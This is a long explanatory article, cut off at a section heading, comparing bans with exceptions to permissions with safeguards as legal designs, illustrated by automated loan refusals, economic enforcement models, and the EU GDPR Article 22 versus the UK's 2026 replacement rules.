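# Prohibition with Exceptions or Permission with Safeguards: Which Protects Better, and What It Means for Frontier AI

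## What is the difference between banning a practice with exceptions and permitting it with safeguards?

A prohibition with exceptions, or default prohibition, forbids a potentially harmful practice unless a listed exception or a licence applies. A permission with safeguards, or conditional permission, allows the practice for everyone who carries out stated safeguards, such as testing, notice, human review or reporting. Most legal systems use both. Drug laws typically forbid possessing morphine but exempt patients with a prescription, while food laws typically let anyone who follows the hygiene rules open a restaurant. Legislators face the choice with each new technology, most recently with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

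A bank, for example, might use software to decide loan applications. An applicant fills in an online form, the software estimates the chance that she will not repay, and the bank turns her down without any employee looking at her case. Lawyers call this a solely automated decision, one made about a person without meaningful human involvement. The software may have relied on a debt she paid off years ago, and she may never find out.

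A legislature that wants to protect a loan applicant could enact a default prohibition, under which no bank may refuse a loan by a solely automated decision unless the applicant has consented or the financial regulator has licensed the bank's system. Or it could enact a conditional permission, under which a bank may refuse loans this way if it tells applicants that it does, gives its main reasons, and has an employee reconsider the case on request.

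### Exceptions, licences and safeguards

Debates about "bans with exceptions" often run together three legal instruments that work quite differently. The loan example shows how.

| | Exception | Licence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the bank may go ahead | The bank, by judging that its case is on the list | An official, on the bank's application | Nobody in advance; every bank may go ahead |
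| When an outsider checks | Afterwards, if a regulator or court looks | Before the first refusal | Afterwards, if a regulator or court looks |
| What the bank must do | Fit the listed case, for example by obtaining consent | Apply, wait, and keep to the licence's terms | Carry out the duty for each applicant |
| What the applicant gains | The listed condition itself, here the chance to say no | An official's check of the system | Notice, reasons and a human review |

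An exception that a bank applies to itself resembles a conditional permission in that the bank starts on its own judgement, and an official may review the decision later or never. If the bank needs a licence, an official must approve it before it serves its first customer. The claim that "bans are hard to enforce" may therefore be true of a ban with self-applied exceptions and false of a ban with licences.

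Legislators also combine the two approaches. A law can forbid automated refusals unless the applicant consents, and still require a human review for applicants who consented. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, takes this form.

### Two wordings, one set of lawful acts

Let X stand for "the bank refuses a loan by algorithm" and C for "the bank offers a human review". "No X unless C" and "X only if C" are logically equivalent. Both mean X → C, which rules out only the combination of X without C. Taken literally, both make C a necessary condition for a lawful refusal, but not a sufficient one. Legislators ordinarily intend it to be sufficient as well, and they can do so with either wording.

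A ban with exceptions and a permission with safeguards are equivalent only if they set the same conditions, and in real statutes they rarely do. Prohibitions tend to list circumstances, such as consent or a contract, while permissions tend to list things the regulated party, such as a bank, must do. Part of the effect people attribute to a law's form comes from this difference in conditions, and a legislature could write either kind of condition into either form.

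The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made a version of this point in "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991). In a later review of Luís Duarte d'Almeida's 2015 book *Allowing for Exceptions*, he described the view as one on which stating an exception separately is "little more than a linguistic fortuity". A drafter can always fold the exception into the rule. A speed limit with an exception for emergencies becomes a speed limit for non-emergency driving. Likewise, "no automated refusals, except with consent" becomes "no automated refusals of applicants who have not consented", which lets banks do exactly what they could do before.

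Schauer's 1991 article also concludes that adding an exception to a rule is no different from changing the rule, a point Claire Finkelstein (2000) quotes in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*. If the legislature later exempts loans under €500, it has passed a narrower ban. Readers can then learn little from the word "ban" in the law's title about how much the law forbids.

Finkelstein, a scholar of criminal law, objects that this view leaves no room for exceptions. She argues that a true exception stands outside the rule it qualifies and leaves the rule intact. The sign "Do not enter unless authorized personnel" contains a qualification, which she doesn't count as an exception. A doctor who goes in because somebody behind the door is having a heart attack is a real exception. Prosecutors must prove the elements of an offence, and she worries that if legislatures may freely relabel an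 element as a defence, the presumption of innocence loses most of its content. The two loan laws are still equivalent under her objection, because each states its conditions explicitly. But her objection suggests that the choice of wording starts to matter in court.

Duarte d'Almeida explains legal exceptions through proof, first in *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions* (2013) and again in his 2015 book, *Allowing for Exceptions*. He develops an idea of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1949 described legal rules as "defeasible", meaning open to defeat by conditions such as duress or self-defence. According to a review of the book on a Rutgers University site, the thesis is that a court can apply a rule without finding that an exception is absent, as long as it has not found that one is present.

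In the loan example, there are three possibilities when consent is disputed: the bank can show that the applicant consented, somebody can show that she did not, or nobody can show either. If the absence of consent is an element of the violation, the bank loses only when somebody can show that she did not consent. If consent is an exception, the bank also loses when nobody can show either. The two rules allow the same acts but lead to different verdicts when the records are missing.

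Schauer, whose earlier view the book criticized, called its argument convincing. Kyriakos Kotsoglou's *The Syntax of Legal Exceptions* (2017) disputes the book's premises about the theoretical status of exceptions. A bank that bears the burden of proving consent will still lose if it cannot do so, however theorists settle that dispute.

### Where the designs part

The two rules treat unforeseen cases differently. Suppose a flood closes the bank's branches, 40,000 people apply online for emergency loans in a weekend, and no legislator thought to list floods as an exception. Under the default prohibition, the bank may not let its software refuse anyone who has not consented, so the doubtful applications wait for staff. Under the conditional permission, the software refuses them at once and the applicants may ask for a review. Defending Balbus in 56 BC, Cicero argued that if an exception makes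 an act unlawful, the act must be lawful where there is no exception. By the same reasoning, a list of exceptions to a ban implies that the ban applies to everything not on the list.

A judge might add a flood exception on the spot. According to Finkelstein, Schauer would allow this only where following the rule would lead to an absurd result, because a rule that gives way whenever it fails to serve its purpose is hardly a rule. Other theorists, including Richard Posner and Richard Tur, hold that new exceptions are always possible in law. Schauer answers that this is true of some legal systems but not others. How strictly a ban applies to unforeseen cases therefore depends partly on a country's judges.

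Suppose instead that the bank's software never refuses anyone but leaves weak applications at the bottom of a queue that nobody reads. Neither law covers this, because both concern refusals, so the outcome depends on whether the legal system allows or forbids what its laws don't mention. Schauer compares a sign reading "Keep off the grass" with one he remembers from the army: "You are not authorized to walk on the grass." The first suggests that people are free to walk anywhere else, and the second suggests a general prohibition of which the sign is only a reminder. In most countries, firms may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. A ban on automated refusals catches unforeseen forms of automated refusal, but it leaves related new practices as free as a conditional permission does.

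The two approaches can divide the burden of proof differently. Under the prohibition, the applicant, or a regulator on her behalf, shows that software alone refused her, and the bank must then produce her consent. Under the permission, the dispute is over whether an employee really reconsidered the case, and if the ordinary rule applies, the person alleging a breach must prove it. The bank holds the logs, and if they are thin, the applicant loses under the permission on evidence that would have won her the case under the prohibition.

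The prohibition has this advantage only by default, because legislators can write a permission that requires the bank to document each review and treats a missing record as a breach. The GDPR applies a similar rule generally, making organisations that process personal data responsible for demonstrating their compliance. The burden also varies in strength. Schauer notes that in criminal law it matters a great deal whether a defendant who claims self-defence must prove it or only raise it, leaving the prosecution to disprove it. Under both designs, the applicant must first establish that no human made the decision, which is the fact she is worst placed to know.

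Courts in many systems interpret exceptions strictly because they reason that a generous reading would defeat the rule. The Court of Justice of the EU does so routinely. The same condition would get an ordinary reading if it were part of a permission. Not all courts read exceptions narrowly, however. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), a case about overtime pay, the US Supreme Court gave the exemptions in a labour statute a "fair reading" rather than a narrow one.

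A dispute over EU data protection law shows that regulators take the difference seriously. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have reworded Article 22 of the GDPR, now a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, as an exhaustive list of cases in which such decisions are permitted. The European Data Protection Board, which unites the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. They noted that the Court of Justice, in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, had read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. They asked for the article to say that a decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless a listed case applies, because the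 listed cases might otherwise be read too broadly.

One exception covers decisions "necessary" for a contract, such as a loan. If "necessary" means that no human could have made the decision, a bank can never use the exception, because clerks decided on loans before computers did. If it means only that automation suits the bank's process, almost every bank qualifies. Under the Commission's text, courts would have judged necessity regardless of whether a human could make the decision. The EDPB and EDPS accepted this clarification but wanted it only in the preamble, because they feared that including it in the article would suggest that automated decisions are generally allowed in contracts.

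The governments took much the same course. In its April compromise, the presidency of the Council, the body that represents the member states, kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and put the point about necessity in the preamble, according to the explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Council announced its overall negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with Parliament could not begin until Parliament had settled its own position, according to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. All this is evidence of what experienced regulators expect from courts, but it does not measure how many more applicants a strict reading would protect.

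The two approaches also differ in what happens when the regulator does not reply, but only where the ban's exceptions are granted by licence. Suppose the bank applies and has heard nothing nine months later. Under a default prohibition, the software stays off, and the delay harms the bank and the customers who would have had quicker answers. Under a conditional permission, the bank can go ahead until the regulator uses its stop power, the authority to halt a practice that is already lawful. The delay then harms applicants whom the software wrongly refuses. An understaffed regulator therefore makes a licensing regime stricter than its text and a conditional permission laxer.

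Legislators can make an agency's silence count as approval rather than refusal. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an application is deemed approved once the deadline passes, if a particular statute provides for this. The deadline is three months unless that statute sets another. The EU's 2006 Services Directive makes tacit approval the normal rule for many service businesses, though states may depart from it for overriding reasons of public interest. Under such a clause, an applicant may go ahead with an otherwise prohibited practice whenever the agency misses its deadline.

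Suppose a ban on automated decisions requires notice and human review only when a bank relies on the consent exception. A bank that never asks for consent breaks the ban but owes its applicants neither notice nor review. They can complain only that it broke the ban, and nobody has told them that it did. If the law instead permits automated decisions on condition of notice and review, the bank owes both to every applicant it refuses by algorithm, and an applicant who received neither can demand both. The legislature could close this gap with a simple drafting change that attaches the duties to every automated refusal, lawful or not.

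A bank facing a ban on automated refusals might hire a clerk to click "confirm" on 300 refusals an hour. This is scope avoidance, which differs from breaking a rule because it arranges a practice to fall outside the legal definition that triggers the rule. If courts accept the click as human involvement, neither the ban nor the safeguards attached to its exceptions apply. A conditional permission with the same trigger fails in the same way, but a permission leaves room for a wider trigger. A legislature would hesitate to ban every refusal in which software played a part, since that would stop much of ordinary banking, but it could require notice and a right of review for all of them, including those the clerk confirms.

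### Bans that officials lift routinely and bans that they lift rarely

"Forbidden without a licence" can describe two very different policies, and German administrative law has terms for this. Its general term for such a rule is *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*, a prohibition subject to permission. Environmental lawyers apply it to permits for industrial plants, the subject of Frank Schreiber's *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*.

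German lawyers call a prohibition "preventive" when the legislature has no objection to the activity itself but wants an official to check it before it begins. The textbook case is building a house, which requires a permit, but an owner whose plans meet the statutory requirements has a right to the permit and can sue for it. A prohibition is "repressive" when the legislature considers the activity itself undesirable and lets officials make exceptions in unusual cases. The German Narcotics Act, for instance, allows licences for its most tightly controlled substances only exceptionally, for scientific or other purposes in the public interest. Under a repressive prohibition, an applicant usually has no right to a licence, only to a decision free of legal error.

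Under a preventive prohibition, the bank would have to submit test results showing how often its software wrongly refuses creditworthy people. If the results met the statutory threshold, the regulator would have to grant the licence. This is close to a conditional permission in which one safeguard, the test, takes place before the software is used and is assessed by an official. A repressive prohibition would ban automated refusals, perhaps with an exception for a single trial in a region without bank branches.

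A preventive prohibition and a repressive prohibition could both contain the sentence "no bank may refuse loans by algorithm without a licence", so the wording alone does not show how restrictive either law is. The approval rate does not show this either. A regulator that grants 95% of applications under a preventive prohibition may be doing its job well, because banks have repaired their software to pass the test before applying, whereas a repressive prohibition with the same approval rate is a ban in name only.

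### The claim under test

The argument that default prohibitions protect people less than conditional permissions do is roughly that exceptions let a large part of the practice through, often with no duties attached. Some firms still covered by the ban also ignore it or restructure to avoid it, so their customers get no safeguards either. On this view, conditional permission protects better because it requires less of each firm but applies to all of them. The opposing argument is that, as described above, a ban puts the burden on the firm, covers unlisted cases, has strictly interpreted exceptions, and, when combined with a licence, stops harm before it occurs. Logic alone doesn't settle which design protects better, so comparing them requires measures that apply to both, and four are enough.

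- Coverage is the share of affected people for whom the rule does any work. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants by algorithm in a year and 900 of them had ticked a consent box. The ban then shields only 100, unless ticking the box was a real choice, in which case the exception gave the other 900 some protection as well.

- Compliance is the share of covered people who get what the rule promises: under the prohibition, a decision in which a human took a meaningful part; under the permission, notice, reasons and a genuine review. Paper compliance is a trap for both. A review desk that upholds every refusal in ten seconds satisfies an auditor who counts desks.

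- Detection is the chance that somebody finds a breach. It depends on the budget for enforcement as well as on the wording. An inspector checking the ban asks whether software decided alone. An inspector checking the permission may have to judge the quality of hundreds of reviews. A refused applicant can help either inspector only if she knows that an algorithm refused her.

- Remedy is what the injured person gets once somebody has found the breach. A court that annuls an unlawful refusal does not thereby grant the loan, and a review held a year late may come after the house has gone to another buyer. A fine paid to the state may deter the next bank, but it leaves this applicant where she was.

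## When does each design leave less harm, in theory?

How many firms obey a rule depends partly on what they gain by breaking it. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to a simple condition. The firm breaks the rule when

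G > p × F

where G is its gain from the violation, p the chance that an enforcer catches it and F the penalty.

The two designs differ in how much a firm gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that using software instead of clerks to refuse loans saves a bank €2 million a year, and that a detected violation costs it €10 million. Under a default prohibition, the bank obeys only if it puts the chance of detection above 20%. Now suppose the law permits the software but requires a human review on request, and that the reviews cost €300,000 a year. The bank can lawfully keep most of the savings, so it gains only €300,000 by skipping the reviews, and a chance of detection above 3% is enough to deter it. With equal fines, the ban requires nearly seven times the detection rate. This is a strong argument for conditional permission, but it fails if missing reviews are more than seven times as hard to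 find as forbidden software.

A legislature could raise the fine instead. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, doubling F deters as much as doubling p. Becker shows that certainty of punishment matters more to offenders who like risk, and severity matters more to those who avoid it. He cites early American estimates for seven felonies in which certainty usually had the larger effect, though these may not apply to banks. Fines also have a ceiling, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem and notes that firms often cause harm far greater than their assets. Once a fine reaches the value of a firm's assets, only better detection or direct control helps.

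### Why a flat ban can be cheaper to police

Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because firms whose activity is worth more than the harm pay the tax and carry on, while the others stop. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that a ban can be easier to enforce. If a state taxes Sunday liquor sales, shops can record them as Saturday sales, so an inspector must go through the books. If the state bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to check whether the shop is open, and any passer-by can report a violation.

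In their model, an enforcer gains A from each conviction, such as a promotion for an official or an unspoiled view for a neighbour who objects to a building. Proving any violation in court costs c. Noticing a breach of the ban costs nothing, but discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K. If A is 10, c is 4 and K is 3, enforcers profit from pursuing either kind of violation, and the tax is better because it keeps the worthwhile firms open. If K rises to 7, an enforcer would spend 11 to gain 10, so nobody checks and nobody pays, while the ban still works. The ban is then better, even though it closes the worthwhile firms too, because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the unchecked industry does more harm than good. If c exceeds 10, neither rule works.

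Some evasion persists even where enforcers check for unpaid tax. If every firm paid, nobody would check, so the share of evaders settles at K/(A − c), which is one half in the first example. In the model this evasion does no damage, because it only changes who holds the money and the right firms still operate. Safeguards are also hard to check from outside, but skipping them does damage. If a bank ignores an applicant's request for a review, for example, she loses that protection.

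One remedy is to reward enforcers more, for example with triple damages or payments to whistle-blowers, but Glaeser and Shleifer argue that larger rewards also attract baseless cases and increase the risk of false convictions.

Their ban has no exceptions, and adding them can destroy its advantage. Suppose the law lets shops sell liquor on Sundays to hotel guests. Of 100 shops, 40 serve only such guests, 30 sell to everyone, and 30 close. A passer-by sees 70 open shops, of which 30 are breaking the law. Most complaints about open shops would be mistaken, so the inspector would again have to examine customers and receipts.

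How much an exception complicates enforcement depends on whether outsiders can see that it applies. Anyone can check the dates of a hunting season. A displayed licence is almost as easy to check, although Glaeser and Shleifer warn that firms can fabricate licences and bribe inspectors. Evidence of consent, necessity or purpose is usually found only in the firm's own files. Even without exceptions, a ban on automated loan refusals is hard to enforce from outside, because the refusal letter can be the same whether a clerk or software made the decision.

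A crude ban also encourages workarounds. Glaeser and Shleifer report that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. Such scope avoidance leaves the inspector with no visible breach to report.

### Precise rules and open standards

Any precise rule has some of the advantage that Glaeser and Shleifer find in bans. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as when it judges whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

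Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a detailed rule on loan reviews costs €5 million to draft and €500 to apply to each case, while a standard requiring a "fair review" costs €500,000 to draft and €2,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 3,000 cases. Drafting a detailed rule would waste money if the practice occurs only a few times a year, and differently each time. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can find out what it requires with little effort or expense.

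Either design can use a rule or a standard. "No automated refusals unless necessary" is a ban whose exception is a standard. "An employee must reply in writing within 14 days" is a permission whose safeguard is a rule, which an inspector could enforce by checking whether an employee sent a written reply on time. The ban may be harder to police.

Kaplow separates this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. A simple rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, but a rule can be as detailed as any standard. A legislature could list twenty precisely defined exceptions to a ban. The ban would then catch fewer harmless cases, and firms would still know in advance what they may do.

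### Control before the harm or after it

A legislature must also decide whether to check firms in advance or hold them liable for harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four criteria: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms' better knowledge favours liability, as do its lower running costs, since courts act only when something goes wrong. Harm that is too large to pay for or too hard to trace favours regulation. On these criteria, liability is poorly suited to wrongly refused loans, because an applicant who doesn't know that software refused her is unlikely to sue.

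His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models this mathematically. Under liability, a firm that could cause harm h, has assets y and would be sued with probability q takes as much care as a harm of q × min(h, y) would justify. If a firm has €20 million in assets, could cause €100 million of harm and would be sued half the time, it acts as if the harm were €10 million.

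Regulation in this model is a conditional permission with one safeguard, a standard of care that every firm must meet before it may operate. Because the regulator doesn't know each firm's risk, it sets one standard to suit the average firm. The safest firms then spend too much on care and the most dangerous too little. Shavell finds that regulation and liability work best together, unless liability is too weak to influence firms. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, and the threat of damages leads the riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires.

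Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add learning over time. In their model a new product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm can pay for tests before launch, and use after launch provides more evidence. The best policy for society has three thresholds for the estimated probability that the product is good. The firm should give up testing if the estimate falls below the lowest threshold, launch if it rises above the highest, and withdraw the product if it later falls below the middle one. Left alone, the firm would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one.

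A regulator with stop power can change this without approving anything in advance. A firm gains nothing by launching a product that the regulator would immediately pull, so it has a reason to gather some favourable evidence first. The firm persists longer with testing under stop power than under damages severe enough to make it withdraw the product at the same point, because stop power lets it keep all its earnings until the order comes. If tests are cheap, though, it also launches on weaker evidence than it would under liability.

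Henry and colleagues find that advance authorisation, which is a ban with licences, outperforms liability when a good product would bring large benefits that the firm can't turn into profit, as with a vaccine that also protects unvaccinated people. In such cases, heavy liability makes the firm abandon promising products too early, and the regulator should approve products on easier terms than would otherwise be ideal so that firms keep testing. Without these wider benefits, liability for the full harm gives the best outcome by itself. Medicines fit the pattern. American drugs take about twelve years to go from pre-clinical testing to approval, and drug companies rarely face liability, whereas most consumer products need no approval and their makers face substantial liability. The comparison between authorisation and liability assumes that firms can pay the damages.

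Henry and colleagues also assume that no firm sells without approval, and Shavell assumes that every firm meets the standard. These assumptions leave out much of the problem of comparing a ban with a permission.

### A small model with disobedience

The following model is this reference's own illustration. It puts disobedience back in and leaves out nearly everything else. Some number of firms want to use a practice, and each one that uses it without safeguards causes harm of 1. Four fractions describe what happens:

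- The exempt share, e, is the fraction of would-be users whom the ban lets through by exception or licence.
- The breach rate, b, is the fraction of the remaining would-be users who ignore the ban.
- The skip rate, s, is the fraction of users under the permission who omit the safeguards.
- The residual harm, r, is the fraction of the original harm that remains when a firm carries out the safeguards.

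Under the ban, exempt firms carry out the safeguards and cause er between them. The non-exempt firms that breach it use no safeguards and cause (1 − e)b. The rest stay out. Average harm per would-be user is therefore

(1 − e)b + er.

Under the permission every would-be user takes part. A fraction s causes the full harm and the others cause r each, which gives s + (1 − s)r, or

r + s(1 − r).

The permission leaves less harm when the second expression is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

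s < (1 − e)(b − r)/(1 − r).

A skip rate can't be negative, so permission can leave less harm than the ban only if b, the share of firms that ignore the ban, exceeds r, the fraction of harm that remains under good safeguards.

Suppose the ban exempts 40% of firms, half of the others ignore it, and safeguards remove 80% of the harm (e = 0.4, b = 0.5, r = 0.2). The ban then leaves 0.38 of the harm, with 0.30 from firms that ignore it and 0.08 from exempt firms, which use the safeguards. Permission protects more if fewer than 22.5% of firms skip the safeguards. If only a tenth of non-exempt firms ignore the ban, it leaves 0.14 and protects more than permission, which leaves 0.2 even when every firm complies.

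These results assume that exempt firms carry out the safeguards. Many laws attach no duties to their exceptions, so each exempt firm causes harm of 1. The ban then leaves harm of (1 − e)b + e. In the first case this is 0.7, so the permission leaves less harm if fewer than 62.5% of firms skip the safeguards. The table keeps e at 0.4 and r at 0.2.

| Breach rate | Do exempt firms carry out safeguards? | Harm under the ban | Permission leaves less harm if the skip rate is below |
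|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.38 | 22.5% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.14 | No skip rate is low enough |
| 0.5 | No | 0.70 | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | No | 0.46 | 32.5% |

Adding safeguards to a ban's exceptions can reduce harm more than enforcing the ban better. If the exceptions carry no safeguards, cutting the breach rate from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the harm left under the ban from 0.70 to 0.46. Adding safeguards to the exceptions lowers it from 0.70 to 0.38, even if the breach rate stays at 0.5.

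Perfect compliance by exempt firms is a generous assumption. It is plausible if an official checks the safeguards before granting a licence, but much less so if firms apply the exception to themselves. If exempt firms skip safeguards at the same rate s as everyone else, they behave identically under both designs. The comparison then depends only on the firms that the ban is meant to stop, and permission leaves less harm when s < (b − r)/(1 − r). If half of those firms ignore the ban, permission now leaves less harm at any skip rate below 37.5%.

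The model also helps clarify whether a weak regulator should prefer one design. If firms disobey both laws at the same rate, the ban with safeguarded exceptions always leaves less harm, whether that rate is 1% or 100%. For the permission to leave less harm, firms must skip safeguards less often than they would breach a ban. The deterrence condition gives a reason to expect this, since a firm gains less by skipping a safeguard than by continuing an entire forbidden practice. Glaeser and Shleifer give a reason to doubt it, since a missing safeguard can be harder to see. If exceptions carry no duties, the permission leaves less harm at equal rates of disobedience below 100% whenever e is larger than r.

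### What the model omits

The comparison counts only harm, not what people lose when a useful practice stops. In the first case the ban keeps out 30% of would-be users. If society loses 0.1 for each of them, for instance because customers wait longer for loans, the ban's harm and losses together rise from 0.38 to 0.41, and the threshold for the skip rate rises from 22.5% to about 26%. The effect is larger when firms obey the ban. With a breach rate of 0.1, the ban keeps out 54% of would-be users, and a loss per excluded user of only one-ninth of the harm cancels its advantage over a permission with perfect compliance.

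The model also holds the number of would-be users fixed, although a permission may attract firms that would never have risked breaking a ban or applied for a licence. With a 10% skip rate, a permission leaves harm of 0.28 per user against the ban's 0.38, but that lead disappears if the permission increases the number of users by more than about 36%. Shavell's 2008 article explains why there may be too many users. If a firm pays for harm only when it has been careless, a careful firm pays for its precautions but not for the accidents that still happen. Suppose each automated decision needs €2 of safeguards and still causes €3 of expected harm. The bank will automate any decision that gains it more than €2, though society benefits only if the gain exceeds €5. Making firms pay for all the harm they cause, careful or not, would correct the incentive, provided that victims sue and firms can pay.

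Averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be users, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster if it operates without safeguards. Cutting the breach rate from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the number of lawbreakers from 300 to 60 and their expected harm by 80%, but the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 95% to 45%. If a single disaster would be intolerable, the regulator needs whichever design can bring the number of unsafeguarded users close to zero. Fines do little here because no firm could pay for the damage, and an order to withdraw would come too late. A licence protects well here only if unlicensed firms can't get the technology.

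Finally, the model treats r as known, but regulators have to learn it, mostly from firms that operate lawfully. Under the ban in the first case, 40% of would-be users operate lawfully and could report accidents, while another 30% operate in secret. Under a permission with a skip rate of 22.5%, more than three-quarters could report. The firms exempt from the ban may also be unusually safe, which would make the practice look less dangerous than it is. A regulator that learns more can improve the safeguards and so reduce r, which gives the permission an advantage that grows over time.

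But learning from use has a drawback when decisions are hard to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects on others become clear only once they are under way, when they are expensive to undo. Two merged companies, for example, are hard to separate. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. A licensing authority can get some of the evidence earlier by requiring trials before launch, which expose fewer people to the risk. But a trial may not show how firms behave once nobody is watching them closely.

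## What changed when the UK replaced its ban on automated decisions with a permission?

Until February 2026, the UK and the EU had almost the same rule for automated decisions, such as software rejecting a job applicant. Both applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which the UK had kept in its own version of the law, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. The UK has since replaced the article with a conditional permission, while the EU still applies the original. The words that trigger the rule hardly changed, so the reform comes closer than most to a controlled comparison of the two designs. It is too recent to have produced evidence about outcomes, so for now the comparison rests on the texts, the case law and the regulator's initial interpretation of them.

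### Article 22, clause by clause

The article opens by giving a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of software to assess traits such as a person's reliability or performance at work. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

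Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. An organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Paragraph 3 requires safeguards for decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

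Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade-union membership. Even an organisation that qualifies for an exception may base a decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law.

An employer that no exception covers, like the bank that never asks for consent, owes the applicant no review under Article 22. But other articles of the GDPR require any organisation that makes such automated decisions to tell people so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

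### A prohibition or a right to object?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had to invoke this "right". If they did, an employer could let software reject applicants until somebody objected; otherwise, the employer had to qualify for an exception first.

Luca Tosoni defended the first reading in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* in 2021. Its supporters could point to the word "right", to the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and to the directive on police data that the EU adopted alongside the GDPR, which explicitly tells member states to prohibit such decisions. The EU's privacy regulators took the opposite view in guidelines they finished in 2018. The consent exception supports their view. If the article only let people object, the exception would have little effect, since people who have consented can already withdraw their consent at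 any time. A right to object also doesn't help people who don't know that software is judging them.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice settled the matter for the EU in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). It read Article 22 as a prohibition because paragraph 2 and the preamble allow the automated decisions it covers only in the listed cases. A German bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's leading credit-scoring agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the article by only preparing the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

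In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer's right of access to her data includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A firm might tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, for instance that she would have passed without one unpaid bill. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court tied this right to Article 22, reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

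Neither judgment binds British courts, which since the end of 2020 may take account of new EU rulings but need not follow them.

### The four British articles

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington.

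The rules apply to solely automated decisions, which Article 22A defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful". It only required anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

Article 22B keeps a default prohibition for sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies when the decision rests entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly agreed to. The second applies when the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and a substantial public interest also justifies using the data. Read literally, this is a little stricter than the EU rule. Under Article 22, an employer relying on the contract exception can use health data if the applicant consents to the use of that data. Under Article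 22B, the applicant's consent must cover all the personal data behind the decision. Article 22B also bars any solely automated decision that matters to the person from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for pre-approved public-interest purposes.

Article 22C sets out the safeguards an organisation must provide, whatever its legal ground. The organisation must inform people about the decisions it takes about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The list in Article 22 did not include the duty to inform. Article 22C does not repeat the word "meaningful", so it leaves open how thorough the human intervention has to be.

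Article 22D lets the Secretary of State change how the rules apply, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The minister can add to the safeguards, fill in their details or rule that a particular measure doesn't satisfy them, but can't weaken them. The minister can also widen or narrow the range of decisions the safeguards cover, by declaring that a kind of case does or does not involve a human meaningfully, or that a kind of decision does or does not count as significant. If a minister ruled that a recruiter's glance at a ranked list is meaningful involvement, none of the safeguards would apply to that practice, even though Article 22C had not changed.

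### One rejected applicant under both rules

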